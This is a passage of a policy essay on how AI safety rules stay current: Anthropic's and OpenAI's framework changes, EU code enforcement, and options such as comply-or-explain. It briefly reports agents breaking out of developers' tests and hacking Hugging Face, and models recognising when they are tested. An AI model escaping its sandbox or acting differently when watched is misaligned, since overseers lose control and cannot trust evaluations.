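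Some later changes tightened Anthropic's commitments and others loosened them. In April, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a risk report and to approve the reviewers. In July, it stopped giving the fully unredacted reports to all staff with ordinary clearance and promised them to at least 200 employees instead, because some material was too sensitive to share widely. Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met one of them in October, almost three months early, by building an automated system for finding ways to bypass its biological-weapons filters. A legislature would have struggled to set that goal because the method did not yet exist when Anthropic adopted it.

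The threshold for automated research has been the hardest to settle. Anthropic added it in 2024, split it in two in 2025, replaced it in February 2026, clarified it in April and revised it again in July. Under the July wording, a model does not cross the threshold if AI progress is steady or slowing overall, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. In November Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it. Mowshowitz disputes this in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, citing METR's estimate that a model of similar ability is speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. The two sides may be measuring different things, but Anthropic decides what the threshold means and would also face the consequences of crossing it.

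### OpenAI's clause on competitors

OpenAI made comparable changes in its 2025 Preparedness Framework. The 2023 version tracked four kinds of risk, including persuasion, or a model's ability to change people's beliefs. In the new version, OpenAI removed persuasion and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. It explained that it would track only risks that were plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. It would deal with persuasion through its rules for users, its code of conduct for models, and investigations of misuse.

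In announcing the new version, OpenAI also wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It argued that such a release would raise the danger for everyone and limit what its own safeguards could achieve. Before loosening its safeguards, OpenAI would have to confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the competitor.

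These conditions are stricter than those in Anthropic's old footnote. But if every company promises to be slightly more careful than the least careful one, standards can still fall a long way. OpenAI also judges the overall risk itself. If a rule only required developers to follow their own frameworks, a company with such a clause in its framework could loosen its safeguards and still comply. A minimum standard would limit how far it could loosen them.

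### From the EU code's final text to its enforcement

The European Commission published the final code of practice on 10 July 2025, and its enforcement powers began 388 days later, on 2 August 2026. The table lists the main Anthropic and OpenAI releases between those dates. It leaves out smaller and cheaper models, and Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. Anthropic's version history and Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* mention several of these models.

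| Period | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Opus 4.5 | GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 |
| January to March 2026 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.3-Codex, GPT-5.4 |
| April to June 2026 | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |

OpenAI and Anthropic have released at least twelve major models, or about one a month, not counting those from Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies released flagship models in the same two weeks around the start of June while calling for a worldwide slowdown.

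Soder and Prović (2025) explain in *From Code to Compliance* that the AI Act used broad terms such as "state-of-the-art" so that it would not go out of date. European standards bodies would normally supply the detail, but that can take years. As a quicker substitute, thirteen experts wrote the code in eleven months, with comments from more than 1,000 participants over four rounds.

If the experts had also included a numerical hacking test that separated safe models from dangerous ones in July 2025, it would probably have been useless by spring 2026. By February 2026 OpenAI was treating a model as "High" for cyber-attacks. Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos* describes how, a few weeks later, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because it could have given attackers ways into nearly all the world's software.

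During those months, the risk that agents would break out of their developers' own tests became prominent. On 21 July 2026, twelve days before enforcement began, OpenAI announced that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, and other companies disclosed similar cases, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The code's fixed list of risks includes loss of control and cyber-attacks, but its procedures fitted these cases less well. The model report is due when a company puts a model on the market, and at least one of the models involved was unreleased.

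Anthropic's self-written policy did worse here. The February 2026 rewrite removed its references to cyber operations without explanation, and GovAI suggests that the company may no longer have thought them likely to cause a catastrophe. Weeks later, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview even though the policy had no cyber threshold. That was cautious, but an outsider could not have predicted it from the policy. The fixed European list was more useful in this case because a company could not delete an item from it.

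Voluntary promises came quickly after the break-ins. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators the same access to its models that its employees have, and OpenAI's Sam Altman followed, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. No legislature had passed a comparable requirement by then, but the companies can withdraw the access whenever they like.

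### Ways to keep a rule current

**Yearly review.** California makes developers review their frameworks every year, and companies that sign the EU code must do the same. This takes little effort, but yearly reviews are too infrequent when new models appear every month, and developers may do no more than update the date on the document. More frequent reviews also cause problems. Anthropic originally tested its models at least every three months, and found that its teams were rushing through tests when they should have been improving them. Reviewing after particular events, such as an escape or a large jump in ability, would work better than shortening the interval.

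**Delegated rulemaking.** Legislators can set the aim and let an agency fill in and update the details. The European Commission, for example, can change the AI Act's computing threshold, although the European Parliament and the member states can object. The Commission may need to change it, because the threshold already covered about 33 models in mid-2025, while the code's drafters expected its safety chapter to cover between 5 and 15 providers at a time, according to Soder and Prović. Delegation gives unelected officials more power, and it works only if they have the staff and political support to use it. In the United States, an agency usually needs a year or more to make a significant rule, and opponents can then sue.

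Instead of writing its own technical rule, a regulator can incorporate a standard by reference, which means requiring companies to follow a document from a standards body. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does this with the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code for pressure vessels. Engineers maintain the code, which saves the regulator work. But American rules normally adopt a particular edition, so publishing a new edition does not change the law.

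Prescribed rules can stay out of date for decades, as US workplace safety limits have. In 1971 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) adopted exposure limits for several hundred chemicals, mostly from a list that a private association of hygienists had drawn up in 1968. OSHA tried to update them together in 1989, but a federal court struck down the new limits in 1992 because the agency had not justified each one separately. Most of the 1971 limits still apply. A law that automatically adopted each new edition of a private standard would avoid this problem, but it would let a private body, perhaps one that the largest developers dominate, change the law.

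ARI's blueprint would never let the public's margin of safety shrink. Similarly, the US Department of Energy may not weaken an efficiency standard for household appliances once it has set one. Manufacturers can therefore invest in better refrigerators without fearing that a later government will let rivals undercut them. The drawback is that mistakes become permanent unless Congress intervenes. That is tolerable for refrigerators because their electricity use is easy to measure. But an early limit on AI models' biological abilities might turn out to measure the wrong thing, and the regulator would need to be able to replace it.

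**Expiry dates.** A law that lapses unless legislators renew it, like ARI's nine-year scheme, forces them to look at it again, but they may not act in time. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave American companies legal protection when they shared information about cyber-attacks. Despite support in both parties, it lapsed at the end of September 2025, and Congress did not revive it until November. An expiry date would also give a developer that disliked a rule a reason to wait for it to lapse, so expiry dates work better for detailed requirements, such as a particular test, than for the whole scheme.

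**Recognition of equivalent rules.** A regulator can accept compliance with another government's rules in place of its own. California lets its emergency office accept certain federal incident reports, and ARI would let federal compliance satisfy a state requirement only where the federal rule covers the same conduct and protects people at least as well. This spares companies duplicate paperwork and lets one government benefit when another updates its rules sooner. Someone still has to decide which rules are equivalent and reassess them whenever either government changes its law. The EU has accepted American arrangements for protecting Europeans' personal data three times, but its highest court struck down the first two decisions, in 2015 and 2020. Thousands of companies then had to find another legal basis for their transfers.

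### Comply or explain

Under a "comply or explain" rule, a company must either follow a published standard or explain publicly why it has not. If the standard threshold were 30 breached networks, Alder, the imaginary developer, could keep its threshold of 60, but it would have to justify the difference publicly. The regulator could update the standard without immediately making every company's framework unlawful, and a company with a better test could use it at once.

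Britain has used this approach for the governance of listed companies since the 1990s. Its code recommends, for example, that different people serve as chair and chief executive. In *Corporate Governance in the U.K.* (2010), Sridhar Arcot, Valentina Bruno and Antoine Faure-Grimaud studied 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. The share of companies that followed every provision they examined rose from about a tenth to more than half over that period.

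The explanations were much weaker. Companies gave no reason in about one in six cases of non-compliance, and in about half they gave only a general reason that did not refer to their circumstances. They often repeated the same explanation year after year, and shareholders seldom seemed to press them for a better one. In a companion paper, *In Letter but not in Spirit*, Arcot and Bruno found that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code performed better than the rest, including those that followed it. That supports letting companies depart from a standard, provided someone reads their explanations.

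British shareholders own the company and can vote against its directors, yet they mostly let poor explanations pass. People whom an AI model might harm have neither power, so a regulator would have to read the explanations and be able to reject them. The EU has something close to this, since companies that stay out of its code have to satisfy the Commission in another way. "Comply or explain" is a flexible minimum standard if a regulator judges the explanations. Otherwise, Alder could write that 60 networks "best reflects our approach to risk" and carry on.

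### From principles to rules

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes changing how specific the law is over time. A principle might be that frontier systems should be safe and secure, while a rule might require developers to test for dangerous abilities using a particular method. Rules are easier and cheaper to enforce and give companies more certainty about what is required, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better to change.

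Schuett and colleagues recommend that governments begin mainly with principles, have regulators and third parties watch closely how developers apply them, and urgently build up regulators' expertise. As knowledge grows, the law should probably contain more rules. The right mix may differ between requirements, and some could be rules from the start. Schuett and colleagues base this advice on seven assumptions and accept that more rules might be better if these are wrong. Two years later, some of the assumptions have held up better than others.

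| Assumption | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Still true of biological weapons, where Anthropic's trials were inconclusive; less true of cyber-attacks, after real break-ins |
| Many safety practices are new | Partly out of date: several companies now use filters against biological misuse |
| Developers are best placed to invent safeguards | Still plausible, as Anthropic's automated search for weaknesses suggests |
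| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Stronger than before: Anthropic cited competitors when it dropped its pause |
| Regulators have limited expertise and access | Still true in California, which needed subpoenas; less so in Brussels, which receives unredacted frameworks |
| Regulators judge company practices better than they write detailed rules | Untested in the American states, which cannot reject a weak framework |
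| Developers can cope with uncertain rules | True financially, but OpenAI and Anthropic responded with legal documents that promise little |

American states have adopted only part of this advice. They gave developers flexibility, but the duty they imposed, to describe an approach to safety, is weaker than a duty to be safe. They also provided little of the close oversight that was meant to come with that flexibility. The EU is closer to the proposal, with broad legal duties, a more detailed code and a regulator that can demand evidence, although the regulator has had enforcement powers for only four months.

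The table also suggests that some requirements are ready to become rules. A legislature could already require developers to isolate hacking tests from the internet, report every escape whether or not anyone is hurt, and publish their reasons before they weaken a safeguard. None of these depends on measuring how dangerous a model is. A numerical limit on how much a model may help with a pathogen would be premature, because neither companies nor governments can yet measure that help reliably.

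Tests also need to change more freely than other requirements. Anthropic told investors that a model's awareness of being tested creates "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", Hindustan Times reports. If a statute named one public test, developers could train for it and models might learn to recognise it. The law could instead require testing and let an agency replace the test, without notice if necessary.

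The American state laws do not require regulators to move from principles to rules. Officials in New York and California can recommend changes, but legislators may ignore them. A statute could instead set a date by which the regulator must either turn a principle into a rule or publish its reasons for waiting. The regulator also needs to be able to return from rules to principles. The NRC began with detailed requirements for a settled technology and had to return to general principles when engineers proposed different reactors. A new way of building AI could make even today's most sensible rule similarly hard to apply.
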